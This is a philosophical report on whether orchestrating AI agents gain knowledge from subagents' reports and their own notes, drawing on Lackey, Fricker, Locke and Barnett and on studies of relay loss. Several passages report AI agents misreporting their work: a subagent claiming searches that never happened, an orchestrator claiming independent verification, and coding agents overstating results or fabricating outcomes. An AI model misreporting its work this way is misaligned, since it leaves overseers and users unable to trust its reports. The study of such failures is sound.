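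To apply the view to subagents, we need to say what it means for a model to know something. Since belief in this report means reliance, a subagent knows a claim if it relies on the claim, the claim is true, and its warrant is good enough that it isn't right by luck. Someone who thinks that no model can know anything must also accept, if necessity holds, that no human user can gain knowledge from a model's testimony, however accurate the model is.

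### Lackey's teacher

Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample to necessity involves Stella, a creationist teacher who doesn't believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella has read the textbooks on evolution, and in a biology lesson she tells her fourth-grade pupils that it did. They believe her. Lackey argues that the pupils now know this, while Stella's disbelief prevents her from knowing it. If so, Stella's testimony has generated knowledge.

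Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker's statements, whatever the speaker believes. The statement has to be reliable, meaning roughly that the speaker wouldn't easily have made it if it were false. Stella's statements about evolution are reliable because she follows good textbooks.

A subagent can be in Stella's position. Suppose it learned in training that Ms Ortega chairs a certain company, but the company's website now names Mr Lund. The orchestrator has told the subagent to go by the website, so it reports that Mr Lund is the chair. But when it later works out how long the chair has served, it counts from the date Ms Ortega started. The subagent has reported the new name without relying on it. On Lackey's view, the orchestrator can still learn from the report who chairs the company, but it can't if necessity holds.

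Lackey also denies that a speaker's knowledge is enough to give a hearer knowledge, even when the hearer believes the speaker and has no reason for doubt. In another of her cases, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin knows he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn, who has no reason to doubt it. But Quinn would have believed Kevin even with strong evidence that he was joking, so Lackey denies that Quinn knows. An orchestrator that accepted every subagent report would have the same problem.

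### Replies from defenders

Elizabeth Fricker argues in "Second-Hand Knowledge" (2006) that a hearer who takes someone's word for something assumes that the speaker knows it. If the speaker doesn't, the hearer's belief rests on a false assumption and isn't knowledge. On this account, Stella's pupils are right about evolution but wrongly assume that she knows what she teaches. Lackey could answer that the pupils need only assume, correctly, that what Stella teaches is accurate.

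On Paul Faulkner's version of the view, the immediate speaker needn't know the claim as long as an earlier speaker in the chain did. The biologists behind Stella's textbook know how humans evolved, and she passes on their knowledge without having it herself. This version suits subagents well, because the people who run the company's website know that Mr Lund is the chair, whatever the subagent relies on.

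Lackey has a stranger case in which nobody in the chain knows. Bertha regularly mistakes deer for horses, but she also lies about the animals she sees, in a pattern that cancels out her mistakes. When she sees a deer, she thinks it is a horse but says it is a deer. Lackey thinks people can learn from Bertha where the deer are. Many readers will be less sure about Bertha than about Stella, but software can easily contain two errors that cancel out. A subagent might swap the day and the month when it reads a date, then swap them back when it writes the date.

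Robert Audi takes a middle position. He holds that testimony can generate justification but can only transmit knowledge the speaker already has. Stella's pupils would then be justified in believing her but would not know that she is right. An orchestrator mostly needs to decide whether to rely on a claim, so it will often make the same decision on Audi's view as on Lackey's.

### Four reports on a board of directors

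Suppose an orchestrator is collecting the names of company directors, as in Anthropic's example. The table gives the simplest version of each view, without Faulkner's amendment.

| The subagent's report | Does the orchestrator know? Transmission view | Does the orchestrator know? Lackey's view |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary of a sound page | Yes, if the subagent knows | Yes, even if the subagent doesn't rely on the claim |
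| Fabricated, but true by luck | No | No |
| Accurate, but leaves out a warning that the subagent saw | No | Yes, if the warning was misleading |
| One of three reports that together support a new conclusion | Yes, by inference, if the subagents know their parts | Yes, by inference, if the reports are reliable |

In the first case, a subagent opens a company's website, finds a list of nine directors, and reports their names. The list is correct and the subagent relies on it. On both views, the orchestrator knows who the directors are, provided that it would have responded to signs of trouble in the report. The views give different answers only if the subagent, like Stella, doesn't rely on what it reports.

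In the second case, the website doesn't load, and the subagent makes up nine plausible names that happen to be right. The subagent doesn't know who the directors are, and it would have reported the names just as confidently if they had been wrong. On both views, therefore, the orchestrator doesn't know who the directors are either.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to find the title of a history essay from clues about its author. One clue was that the author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A subagent reported a comprehensive search and named the historian Alexis Peri, to whom it attributed seven talks. But the log contains no searches by the subagent, and several of the talks weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report, said it had independently verified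 every clue, and gave the right title.

The subagent may have remembered Peri from training, and so might even have known that she was the author. It reported who she was and how it had found her, and the second claim seems to have been false. Fricker's reply to Lackey fits this case better than it fits Stella's classroom, since an orchestrator that trusts a name because a subagent reported searching for it is relying on a search that may never have happened.

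### A warning that never reaches the orchestrator

In the third case, a notice above the list of directors says that the page is out of date. The subagent ignores the notice and reports the nine names without mentioning it. The names are right, but the notice is a defeater for the subagent's belief, so the subagent doesn't know who the directors are. If necessity holds, the orchestrator doesn't know either.

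Lackey's answer depends on whether the notice is correct. In her example, Persia ignores her eye doctor's warning, believes that she sees a badger, and later tells her friend Fred about it. Her eyes are in fact working perfectly, and Fred has good reason to trust her and doesn't know about the warning. Lackey thinks that Fred knows there was a badger, although Persia doesn't.

Likewise, if the notice is left over from an old redesign and the company keeps the list current, the orchestrator can know who the directors are. If the notice is correct and the list is right only because no director happened to leave, the report isn't reliable, and Lackey too would deny that the orchestrator knows.

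It is odd that the orchestrator should know something only because the subagent left a warning out of its report. But this gives subagents no reason to leave warnings out, because a subagent that finds the notice usually can't tell whether it is misleading. If the subagent reports the notice, the orchestrator loses its warrant but can regain it by checking the company's latest annual filing, which it otherwise has no reason to do.

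Wang and Mannby found that weaker subagents' summaries often omitted the sign that a record was doubtful, and that orchestrators then often repeated the record's claim. An orchestrator can also cause such omissions by asking only for a list of names. A better output format would include space for anything on the page that casts doubt on the answer.

An agent can also drop a subagent's doubts after receiving its report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trying to find out why an audio program was silent. A delegated assessment suggested that one part of the program might not be receiving sound. The agent's final report stated as a fact that this part carried no audio, although nobody had tested it separately. The assessment had only raised a possibility, so on either view it couldn't give the agent knowledge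 of the cause.

### A conclusion that no subagent had

In the fourth case, three subagents each report the directors of a different company. The orchestrator notices that Dana Whitlock is on all three lists and concludes that she sits on all three boards. None of the subagents had this information.

This looks like generation, but it isn't the kind Lackey describes. Stella's pupils believe exactly what she told them. Nobody told the orchestrator that Whitlock sits on three boards. It took the premises from testimony and reached the conclusion by inference, so a defender of the transmission view can accept that it knows something no subagent knew. (Reductionists describe all testimony as supporting an inference, from "she said so" to "it is so", but that inference ends with the claim the speaker made.)

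The conclusion depends on every premise being true. Suppose each report is 90% likely to be right about Whitlock, independently of the others. The probability that she sits on all three boards is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The orchestrator also has to assume that the three lists refer to the same Dana Whitlock, which no subagent had any reason to check.

Inference can also go wrong when reports leave out the evidence behind them. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two detectives each say that exactly one person stole the curry from a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth did. A listener who doesn't hear the names seems justified in believing that there was one thief.

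The Encyclopedia uses the detective case to argue against the view that a hearer inherits the speaker's evidence, since the detectives' combined evidence doesn't support a single thief. The case also shows how a short report can mislead an orchestrator. Suppose two subagents each report that a company lost one director this year. The orchestrator would probably treat the reports as agreeing. But if the first subagent had read that Steph left and the second that Seth left, the orchestrator should consider whether the company lost two.

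### How often single reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports by coding agents, all from real sessions with developers, against the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim went beyond the record or contradicted it, and 57 had three or more such claims. Most of the reports were for human users, so the rate for subagents reporting to an orchestrator may differ.

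A report with one bad claim may still have many good ones. Yang and colleagues tested their error detector on 2,356 claims, and the scores they give imply that roughly a fifth of the claims were false or unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims may still have been true, like the made-up list of directors.

They also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. For instance, one agent told a user that a rebuilt plugin should start normally. The agent had tested the plugin only with a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin still hung when the user tried it. Users probably notice broken software more readily than wrong explanations, so this sample may exaggerate how common such overstatements are.

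Weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examines ten claims by agents in a working multi-agent system that they had fixed something. Four of the claims failed a check of the code. In two of those four, the agent had either changed the wrong file or changed the right one and misnamed it, and the check couldn't show which. An agent that misnamed the file might have known what it had done and still told the others something false. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also warns that nearly all such evidence comes from expert reviewers or a single model acting as judge.

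Wang and colleagues studied 2,790 runs of research agents using three leading models from 2025. Models proposed possible errors, and human experts made the final decision on each. They found at least one harmful error in 67.7% of all runs and in 36.9% of the runs that reached the right answer. Errors appeared in 2.9% of the search steps, compared with 60.5% of the steps in which an agent chose between candidates or settled on an answer. Agents seem to go wrong much more often when interpreting evidence than when searching for it. A subagent has usually made some of these decisions before it writes its report, so the orchestrator receives them without the steps that led to them.

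### What an orchestrator can check

These figures give some idea of how well a check might work, though not of how often orchestrators check a report before using it. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the full record of the work and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it found about 60% of them. A detector they built on the same model, with specific checks for the kinds of error they had seen, found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. The detector may do less well elsewhere, because it was tested on coding reports and its checks came from research on similar reports.

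An orchestrator normally has less to work with, because it receives only the subagent's final message. Anthropic suggests that subagents save some of their work to files and pass the orchestrator a reference, to avoid losing information in what it calls a "game of telephone". The orchestrator can then open the file when a claim matters. If the file includes the page the subagent used, the orchestrator no longer has to trust the subagent's summary, though it still has to trust the page's author.

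Without such a file, an orchestrator may judge a report by the subagent's name. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, found that changing a subagent's displayed model name can change whose report prevails. An accurate name is some evidence of how reliable a subagent generally is, but it can't show whether the subagent opened the page this time.

Checking a few claims at random is a better test. If one claim in five in a long report is unsupported, an orchestrator that checks five random claims against their sources has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one such claim. A report that passes could still have errors, so the orchestrator should also check any claim that its answer depends on. For the conclusion about Dana Whitlock, it could open all three companies' lists of directors and see whether the biographies describe the same person.

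## A finding relayed through many agents

A subagent's report is often only one of several steps between a source and the final answer. The subagent may have read a summary instead of the study itself, and the orchestrator may shorten the report before another model turns it into an answer. Each of them can make a small change that looks harmless, and none of them sees how the changes add up.

### One finding in five versions

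The example in this table is invented. A researcher called Lindqvist tests cherry juice on people who sleep badly, and four later writers each work only from the version before theirs.

| Writer | Version | What this version drops |
|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist's study | "In our 2019 trial of 42 adults with mild insomnia, those who drank cherry juice slept 25 minutes longer. Cherry juice may help some people with mild insomnia." | |
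| Health website's summary | "In a 2019 trial, Lindqvist found that cherry juice may help people with insomnia sleep 25 minutes longer." | The sample size, and that the insomnia was mild |
| Subagent's report | "Lindqvist's 2019 trial found that cherry juice helps people with insomnia sleep 25 minutes longer." | "May" |
| Orchestrator's digest | "Lindqvist found that cherry juice helps people sleep 25 minutes longer." | The date, and that the people had insomnia |
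| Final answer | "Research shows that cherry juice helps people sleep 25 minutes longer." | The name of the source |

The final answer makes a much stronger claim than Lindqvist did, even though the agents invented no figures and passed on the 25 minutes unchanged. It leaves out the size of the groups, and a difference between two groups of about 21 people could easily be due to chance. It also drops "may", which was Lindqvist's own judgment of how much the trial had shown. Also missing are the date, which would have prompted a careful reader to look for later trials, and Lindqvist's name, which would have helped them find this one.

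### Locke's rule about copies

John Locke noted in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (in the chapter "Of the Degrees of Assent") that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but rejected a copy of a copy. He thought the same caution should apply to testimony in general. A credible person's own report is good proof, a second person's report of it is weaker, and a third person's is weaker still. He criticised people who did the reverse and treated old claims as certain because many writers had repeated them.

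Locke says that repetition can't make a claim more probable than its original source made it. A claim that rests on a single witness is only as credible as that witness, even if hundreds of people cite it later. He also says that each retelling weakens the evidence.

One objection to the second claim is that faithful copying needn't weaken anything. If software copies Lindqvist's paragraph from file to file a thousand times, the last copy is as good as the first. Locke expected decay because of the faults of people who retell things, such as passion, self-interest, carelessness and misunderstanding. A copier without these faults would do no damage. The first claim would still hold, because perfect copying can't add people to Lindqvist's trial.

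A defender of Locke could reply that someone who reads the thousandth copy usually can't tell whether the other 999 were faithful. They have more people to trust, so their grounds are weaker even if the text is perfect. This is a good reply when people retell something in new words, but a poor one when software copies files, because readers have excellent reasons to trust the software. Agents can copy text or retell it. A summary is a retelling, so the damage depends on how often agents make mistakes when they write one.

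### A model with two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the original source is right with probability *a*. Each agent that relays the answer has a probability *e* of passing on the other one by mistake, independently of the other agents' mistakes.

Let *p* be the probability that the current message is right. The next message is right if the current one is right and the agent copies it correctly, or if the current one is wrong and the agent's mistake happens to correct it:

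next *p* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *p*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives:

next *p* − 1/2 = (*p* − 1/2)(1 − 2*e*)

So each relay multiplies the message's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2*e*. The advantage starts at *a* − 1/2, and after *n* relays:

accuracy = 1/2 + (*a* − 1/2)(1 − 2*e*)ⁿ

| Relays | Accuracy if *a* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.05 | Accuracy if *a* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.01 |
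|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 0.766 | 0.907 |
| 10 | 0.657 | 0.868 |
| 20 | 0.555 | 0.800 |

For a reader who began with no opinion, the odds that the answer is right are 19 to 1 when it comes straight from the original source, but only about 3.3 to 1 after five relays with a 5% error rate. If *e* is zero, accuracy stays at *a* however long the chain is, as Locke's critic expects. If *e* is between zero and 1/2 and the source is right more often than not, accuracy falls with each relay, as Locke expects.

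Real errors differ from this model in at least three ways. First, most questions have many wrong answers, so a second mistake seldom restores the right one. If later mistakes never restore it, accuracy after five relays is 0.95 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.735, and it falls towards zero instead of 1/2 as the number of relays grows.

Agents also tend to drop hedges more often than they add them. Suppose each agent drops a "may" 20% of the time but adds one to a firm claim only 5% of the time. After enough relays, about 20% of all findings would include "may", whether or not they did originally, so a reader could learn almost nothing about the evidence from the word.

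Agents built on the same model are likely to share errors. Suppose the model misreads the same 5% of findings every time, but its rewrites are so clear that later agents copy them perfectly. Accuracy would fall to 0.905 at the first relay and stay there. The chain would lose less accuracy than the formula predicts, but its errors would be harder to catch, because an agent that checked the original would misread it the same way.

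### How much survives repeated relaying

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. They took 150 texts from each of three collections (news, book summaries and film scripts) and used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged what share of each version's claims the original text supported.

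The damage depended heavily on the language. For news translated by Llama, the score fell about four and a half times as steeply through Thai as through French. In one story, a lorry driver was fined after his load fell and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000, and after 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. When each round passed through both French and Thai and the two models shared the translation, the original supported only about 6% of the claims after ten rounds.

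Mohamed and colleagues also found that factual accuracy fell when models repeatedly rephrased 30 news stories in English, which is closer to what most agents do than translating through Thai. In translation, stricter instructions reduced the loss, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random. With almost no randomness, accuracy in translation through French slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. The study's measure probably understates the loss from omissions, because a version that leaves out the sample size can still score perfectly if everything it keeps is true.

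Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, ran a test closer to ordinary handoffs between agents. Each message contained twelve invented facts about a task, such as who owned it and when it was due, and six agents in turn had to pass on all of them. With a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six relays, and most of the loss happened at the first relay. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, between 61% and 82% survived, depending on the format of the messages.

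The small model's results also show how badly a constant error rate can fit. When Zeng told it to write prose that kept every fact and copied names and numbers exactly, it kept 96.2% of the facts at the first relay. At that rate it would have kept 79% after six relays, and it kept 82%. When it had to use JSON, a format with labelled fields, it kept only 80% at the first relay, a rate that would have left 26% after six, but it kept 75%. It had trouble getting the facts into the fields, but once they were there it mostly copied them correctly.

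Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. After the third relay, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one in some of the small model's messages. Three relays later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of these chains, depending on the format. The correct name survived about as often in matching chains that were left unaltered.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studies agents that first had to work out what to pass on, unlike the agents above, which knew this exactly. Eight agents took turns at a small game with hidden rules, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Liu compared this chain with a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything. The chain did worse in all six models tested, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience.

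The notes were long enough to hold all the rules, since the games' designers had stated them within the same limit. The agents also usually kept facts accurate when passing them on. In the two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 87% to 89% of the time. Liu thinks the main problem was that some rules took several rounds to discover. An agent saw a clue, didn't realise it mattered, and left it out, so the next agent couldn't combine it with a clue of its own. The same thing could happen in research if a subagent leaves out an odd detail that would have explained a puzzle in someone else's report.

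### Hedges and attributions

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran the best test of what happens to words like "may". They passed a 195-word news story about library repairs through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash, asking the model each time to share "the important parts" with the next agent. They repeated this 100 times and tracked 26 details. On average, about nine details (34%) survived, and most of the others were lost in the first 20 steps.

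The city's name always survived, and the organisation's name survived half of the time. About half of the hedged phrases were gone after a single relay, and quotations lasted little longer. A hedge could therefore disappear in a chain as short as the one in the cherry juice example. But the story had only two phrases that counted as hedges, and one of them, that the mayor "acknowledged concerns", is arguably a report of what she said rather than a hedge.

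Ghafouri and Ferrara started chains with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident. The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness, and after 100 steps they had all moved to about 4.4. Tentative texts became firmer and overconfident texts became more cautious, so a reader could learn very little from the final tone about how sure the original author had been.

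Attributed opinions were also poorly preserved. Another text described three views of data privacy, each held by different people. By the end of the chains, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, based on a keyword count, and the agents had increasingly recast the disagreement as a framework for understanding the issue. Asking for the important parts encourages this kind of cutting, and an instruction to keep every qualification might well have preserved more.

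In follow-up experiments, people rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered the facts less well after reading the relayed versions. Readers therefore can't be expected to notice that a text has lost its evidence.

### Restoring the evidence or recording its path

The most direct remedy is to send the original passage with each summary. If Lindqvist's two sentences had accompanied the claim about cherry juice, the last agent would have had the sample size and the word "may". Sending the passage gives later agents whatever support it provides for the claim, as long as software copies it, since a model retyping it could introduce new errors. It doesn't help if the first agent picked the wrong passage, or left out a later paragraph in which Lindqvist says that half of the participants dropped out.

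Liu tested a related remedy that kept the notes at 300 characters but let each writer read the full record of all earlier rounds first. In the ten games where each model had lost the most, this recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Games chosen for their large losses may exaggerate the benefit. Across all 56 games, the remedy recovered about 61% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss.

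An address takes much less text to send than a passage, but it restores no missing detail until someone opens the source. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) explains why by dividing an agent's risk of error into the lowest risk achievable with the information it has and the extra risk from using that information badly. Rereading the same reports can reduce only the extra risk, while opening a source can lower the minimum too. For example, the orchestrator's digest omits that the trial had 42 participants, and an agent can't work that out however carefully it thinks about the digest.

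Ao and colleagues assume that sources don't change and return accurate answers. Web pages do change, so a dated copy of the study is safer than a live link. Ao and colleagues also show that a short report can be useful for pointing the receiver to the right place. An agent sending the study's address would do well to add "The study lists serious limitations in its last section", because that gives the next agent a reason to open it.

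**Provenance** is the path from the original observation or source to the current report. For the cherry juice claim, it runs from Lindqvist's trial through the website, the subagent and the orchestrator. A structured evidence record can list these steps in labelled fields, along with details such as the date, the sample size and how strongly the author stated the claim.

A field that keeps "42 adults" or "may" preserves part of the evidence, while a field that lists the agents only records the path the claim took. A complete list of four relays doesn't make the claim more likely to be true, but it can serve as a warning and show where to check. If the subagent had entered 420 participants by mistake, though, later agents would probably have copied the error.

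Experimental evidence for structured records is mixed. When Liu asked GPT-6.1 Sol to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open, its chains did no better than with ordinary notes of the same length. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, organising the evidence by source barely improved the models' use of track records, but it made two larger Qwen models 9 to 11 points more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins.

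The remaining remedy is for the last agent to open the study and check the draft answer against it. This can restore the warrant that the chain has lost. In the two-answer model, an agent that replaces the relayed answer with its own reading of the original has an accuracy of 0.905, whether the chain before it had two relays or twenty. The check has to use the original, since comparing the answer with the orchestrator's digest would find nothing wrong. It is also better for a different model or a person to do the check, since the agents in the chain may all misread the study in the same way.

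After such a check, the answer about cherry juice might be that people with mild insomnia slept 25 minutes longer in one 2019 trial of 42 adults, and that the researcher thought the juice may help some of them. By Locke's first rule, relaying the finding carefully cannot justify more confidence than that. To justify more confidence, an agent has to find another trial, and it can start by searching for any published since 2019.

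## An agent's own notes as memory or testimony

An agent can also relay findings to itself by writing a summary of its work and continuing from that summary once the original work is no longer in its context. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on those models, describes how this went wrong when Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue.

Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the system. The model received a screenshot and some data from the game's memory and chose which buttons to press. It kept three main goals and several lesser ones in its context. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the list of recent actions, and every 1,000 turns the system compressed the summaries again.

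False statements about the game sometimes got into the goals and summaries, and the model kept acting on them by pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals. For example, it might walk into a house and out again to try to get a guard blocking the way to move. *Gemini 2.5* calls this "context poisoning" and says it can take a very long time to undo.

A related error began in Gemini's training. In Pokémon Blue, the player gets past a thirsty guard by giving him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original game. Gemini confused the versions and spent many hours trying to find the tea.

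The agent also had a map, but software wrote it, not the model. The software recorded each square the player explored and took the square's type from the game's data. The misinformation Google describes was in the goals and summaries, where the model wrote its conclusions in its own words.

### What an agent keeps between sessions

Agents that do office work or programming keep similar notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, describes a folder of files that Claude can write in one session and read in the next. The software automatically gives Claude instructions to view the folder before doing anything else and to assume that it could lose its context at any moment.

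The developer's application stores the files and carries out Claude's requests to create, edit or delete them. When Claude opens a note, the application returns the text as a tool result. In Anthropic's recommended format, a list of files shows their names and sizes, and an open file shows numbered lines. Neither shows a date or an author, though a developer can add both.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each session with a fresh context and loads into it instructions that people wrote for the project and notes that Claude wrote itself. The notes record corrections from the user and things Claude has found out, such as how to build the program. Anthropic describes both the instructions and the notes as context, not as settings that the software enforces.

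Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a feature that summarises a conversation when it reaches a set length, by default 150,000 tokens, and then drops the earlier messages. The default prompt includes an instruction for Claude to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but no instruction to record the evidence behind each learning. A developer can replace this prompt, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains how to keep the most recent turns word for word.

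Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another feature, which clears the oldest tool results and replaces them with placeholder text. An agent's own sentence "tests pass" can therefore remain in its context after the test output is gone.

A different model may even have written the summary an agent reads. *Compaction*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), documents this option in Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. By default, the model under test writes the summary, but a developer can assign the job to another model.

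### Burge and Dummett on keeping what one knows

A mathematician who proves a result on line 3 of a long proof can simply use it on line 40, without arguing that she seems to remember proving it, that her memory is usually right, and that the result is therefore probably true. Tyler Burge, whose Acceptance Principle allows people to believe what they hear by default, thinks memory makes this possible by preserving a belief along with its warrant. Matthen's *Is Memory Preservation?* quotes Burge as saying that reasoning presupposes that an earlier step can return "with unchanged warrant".

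In "Testimony and Memory" (1994), Michael Dummett compared testimony to memory, as defenders of the transmission view often do. He held that memory keeps knowledge that came from another source and is not a source itself, and that testimony likewise passes knowledge from one person to another.

If an agent's notes work like this, an agent that reads "tests pass" can carry on as the mathematician does, without considering how reliable its notes are, because the claim keeps the warrant it had in the earlier run. But if the earlier run was only guessing, the claim is still only a guess.

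Matthen agrees with Burge that people can use what they remember without first arguing that memory is reliable, but he thinks Burge's account is too simple. While away from Vancouver, Matthen believed that Rob Feenie was the executive chef of a restaurant there. When a friend told him that someone else now had the job, he came to believe that Feenie used to be the chef. His belief had changed although he had forgotten nothing. Matthen concludes that memory preserves a trace, which the mind combines with the person's other knowledge to construct a belief.

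He also lists things he once believed that may no longer be true, such as "The unemployment rate is about six percent". His reasons for believing this then aren't good enough for believing it now. The note "Tests pass" is also a claim about the time of writing, and an agent that reads it a week later needs to know what has changed since.

### Barnett's detective and his diary

On the **diary model**, remembering is like reading an old diary. It gives people evidence of what they used to think, which is evidence of what is true. Barnett (2015) traces this model to Descartes and argues against it in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*

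John Pollock, one of its recent defenders, pointed out that people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. Someone who reaches the end of a long argument is no longer thinking about its first steps, so Pollock concluded that those steps can't be their present reasons for believing the conclusion. They rely instead on an apparent memory of having established something.

In Barnett's main example, the Detective Story, a detective studies his clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later he tells the chief of police that it was Plum, without recalling the clues. Barnett thinks the detective's justification still depends on how good the clues are. The chief doesn't know the clues, so his justification depends on his reasons for trusting the detective.

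In the sequel, set years later, the detective has forgotten both the clues and his conclusion. He finds his old diary and reads that it was Plum. Barnett now compares him to the chief. The detective has to decide whether to trust the person who wrote the entry, even though he wrote it himself.

To show why the chief's position differs from that of someone who remembers, Barnett imagines a hearer with two sources. Sherlock has good reasons for what he says and Clouseau doesn't, but the hearer has no evidence that either is more credible. Barnett then argues roughly as follows:

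1. Suppose the hearer is justified in believing Sherlock but not in believing Clouseau.
2. Someone who isn't justified in believing a claim must be justified in withholding belief from it.
3. The hearer could then be justified in believing Sherlock while withholding belief from Clouseau.
4. But this would be irrational, because the hearer has no reason to prefer Sherlock.
5. So the hearer must be equally justified in both beliefs, or in neither.

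The same argument applies to two diary entries, one based on good reasons and the other on bad ones, if the reader sees only the conclusions. It doesn't apply to someone who formed two beliefs this week and still remembers why, because that person can reconsider the bad reasons and give up the belief based on them.

Barnett explains the difference by a person's reasons for holding a belief. The detective's reasons for his original belief are his clues, even while he is thinking about something else. When he reads the diary years later, he forms a new belief, and his reason for it is that the entry names Plum. If he recorded the clues on another page, they don't support his new belief until he reads them.

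The three positions fit into a small table. (Burge writes mainly about knowledge, so his place in it partly depends on Barnett's reading of him.)

| Position | What memory does | What testimony does |
|---|---|---|
| Burge and Dummett | Preserves a belief and its warrant | Passes these on to someone else |
| Diary model | Gives evidence of what one used to think | Gives evidence of what someone else thinks |
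| Barnett | Preserves a belief and its reasons | Gives evidence of what someone else thinks |

Philosophers who, like Jennifer Lackey, think a source's actual reliability matters will reject Barnett's conclusion about Sherlock and Clouseau. They can say the hearer gets something better from Sherlock, even if the hearer can't tell. But an agent deciding whether to check a note can only use differences it can detect, so Barnett's account is more useful for that decision.

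### A new run reads the note

Suppose an agent wrote a note on Monday, and a new run of the same model reads it on Thursday. There are three good reasons to call the note memory. The two runs have the same weights, so the new run would probably have interpreted Monday's evidence the same way. They share a goal, so the earlier run had no obvious motive to deceive. And the earlier run wrote the note for a later run to use. The note even seems to have been endorsed in the past, as Clark and Chalmers said of the information in Otto's notebook, provided that the earlier run counts as the same agent.

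The argument for treating the notes as testimony is that the new run has only the text. It can't recall the test output, or how carefully the earlier run read it. Sharing weights with that run doesn't help, because nothing that happened on Monday changed the weights. The new run also can't tell from the text alone whether a user, a colleague or another program edited the file on Wednesday, though the application could keep a record of changes.

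On Barnett's account, the new run is like the detective with his old diary. An agent in the middle of a session is more like the detective talking to the chief. If the test output is still in its context, the agent can go back to it, as the detective can go back to his clues. Compaction can remove that output within a single session, perhaps without anyone noticing, and the agent is then like the detective with the diary.

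A defender of the memory view could answer that the agent consists of the model and its files together, so the new run already believes the note before opening it. Barnett considers this possibility for Otto. He doubts that the diary is part of Otto's mind, but accepts that if it is, the reasons Otto recorded there are also Otto's reasons. This helps an agent only if it recorded its reasons. If it wrote only "tests pass", it would hold a belief whose grounds it has forgotten, which Barnett sets aside as a harder case.

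Even if human memory is less faithful than Burge thought, as Matthen argues, that is no reason to check notes less carefully. It may mean that reading a note isn't so different from remembering, but that is a reason to check some memories more carefully.

In Liu's experiment with a game of hidden rules, agents that left notes for one another did not do as well as a single agent that remembered everything. This suggests that the difference between reading a predecessor's notes and remembering matters in practice.

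The testimony view fits better, though the source is unusually familiar. In Fricker's terms, the new run has good grounds for thinking the writer sincere, as long as nobody has altered the file. It has weaker grounds for thinking the writer competent, since agents often overstate what their work has achieved.

### A note that reads "tests pass"

Suppose a programmer has asked an agent to release the software if it is ready. The agent's whole note is "tests pass", with no record of the command or date.

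On the preservation view, the new run may rely on the note if the earlier run had good grounds for it. The new run is warranted in believing that the tests passed if the earlier run executed all 200 and saw them succeed, but not if it executed only two or just expected them to pass. The new run can't tell which of these happened, so the view doesn't help it decide whether to release the software.

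On the testimony view, the agent should ask how often notes like this one are right, and how long they stay right. In an invented example, such notes are true 90% of the time when the agent writes them, and each later editing session has a 95% chance of leaving the tests passing. If nobody has edited the code since, the probability that the tests pass now is 0.90. After six sessions it is 0.9 × 0.95⁶, or about 0.66, ignoring the chance that someone broke the tests and then fixed them. If the note has no date, the agent doesn't know which figure applies.

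Now suppose the note reads: "5 October, 14:10. Ran the full test suite on version 3.2. 212 passed, 3 skipped. Output saved in test-log.txt."

| What the note contains | If notes are memory | If notes are testimony |
|---|---|---|
| "Tests pass" | The agent may rely on it if the earlier run had good grounds, which it can't see | The agent may rely on it as far as it has reason to trust such notes |
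| The command, date, version and saved output | The agent has kept its reasons and can judge them | The agent can compare the claim with the output and see whether the code has changed |

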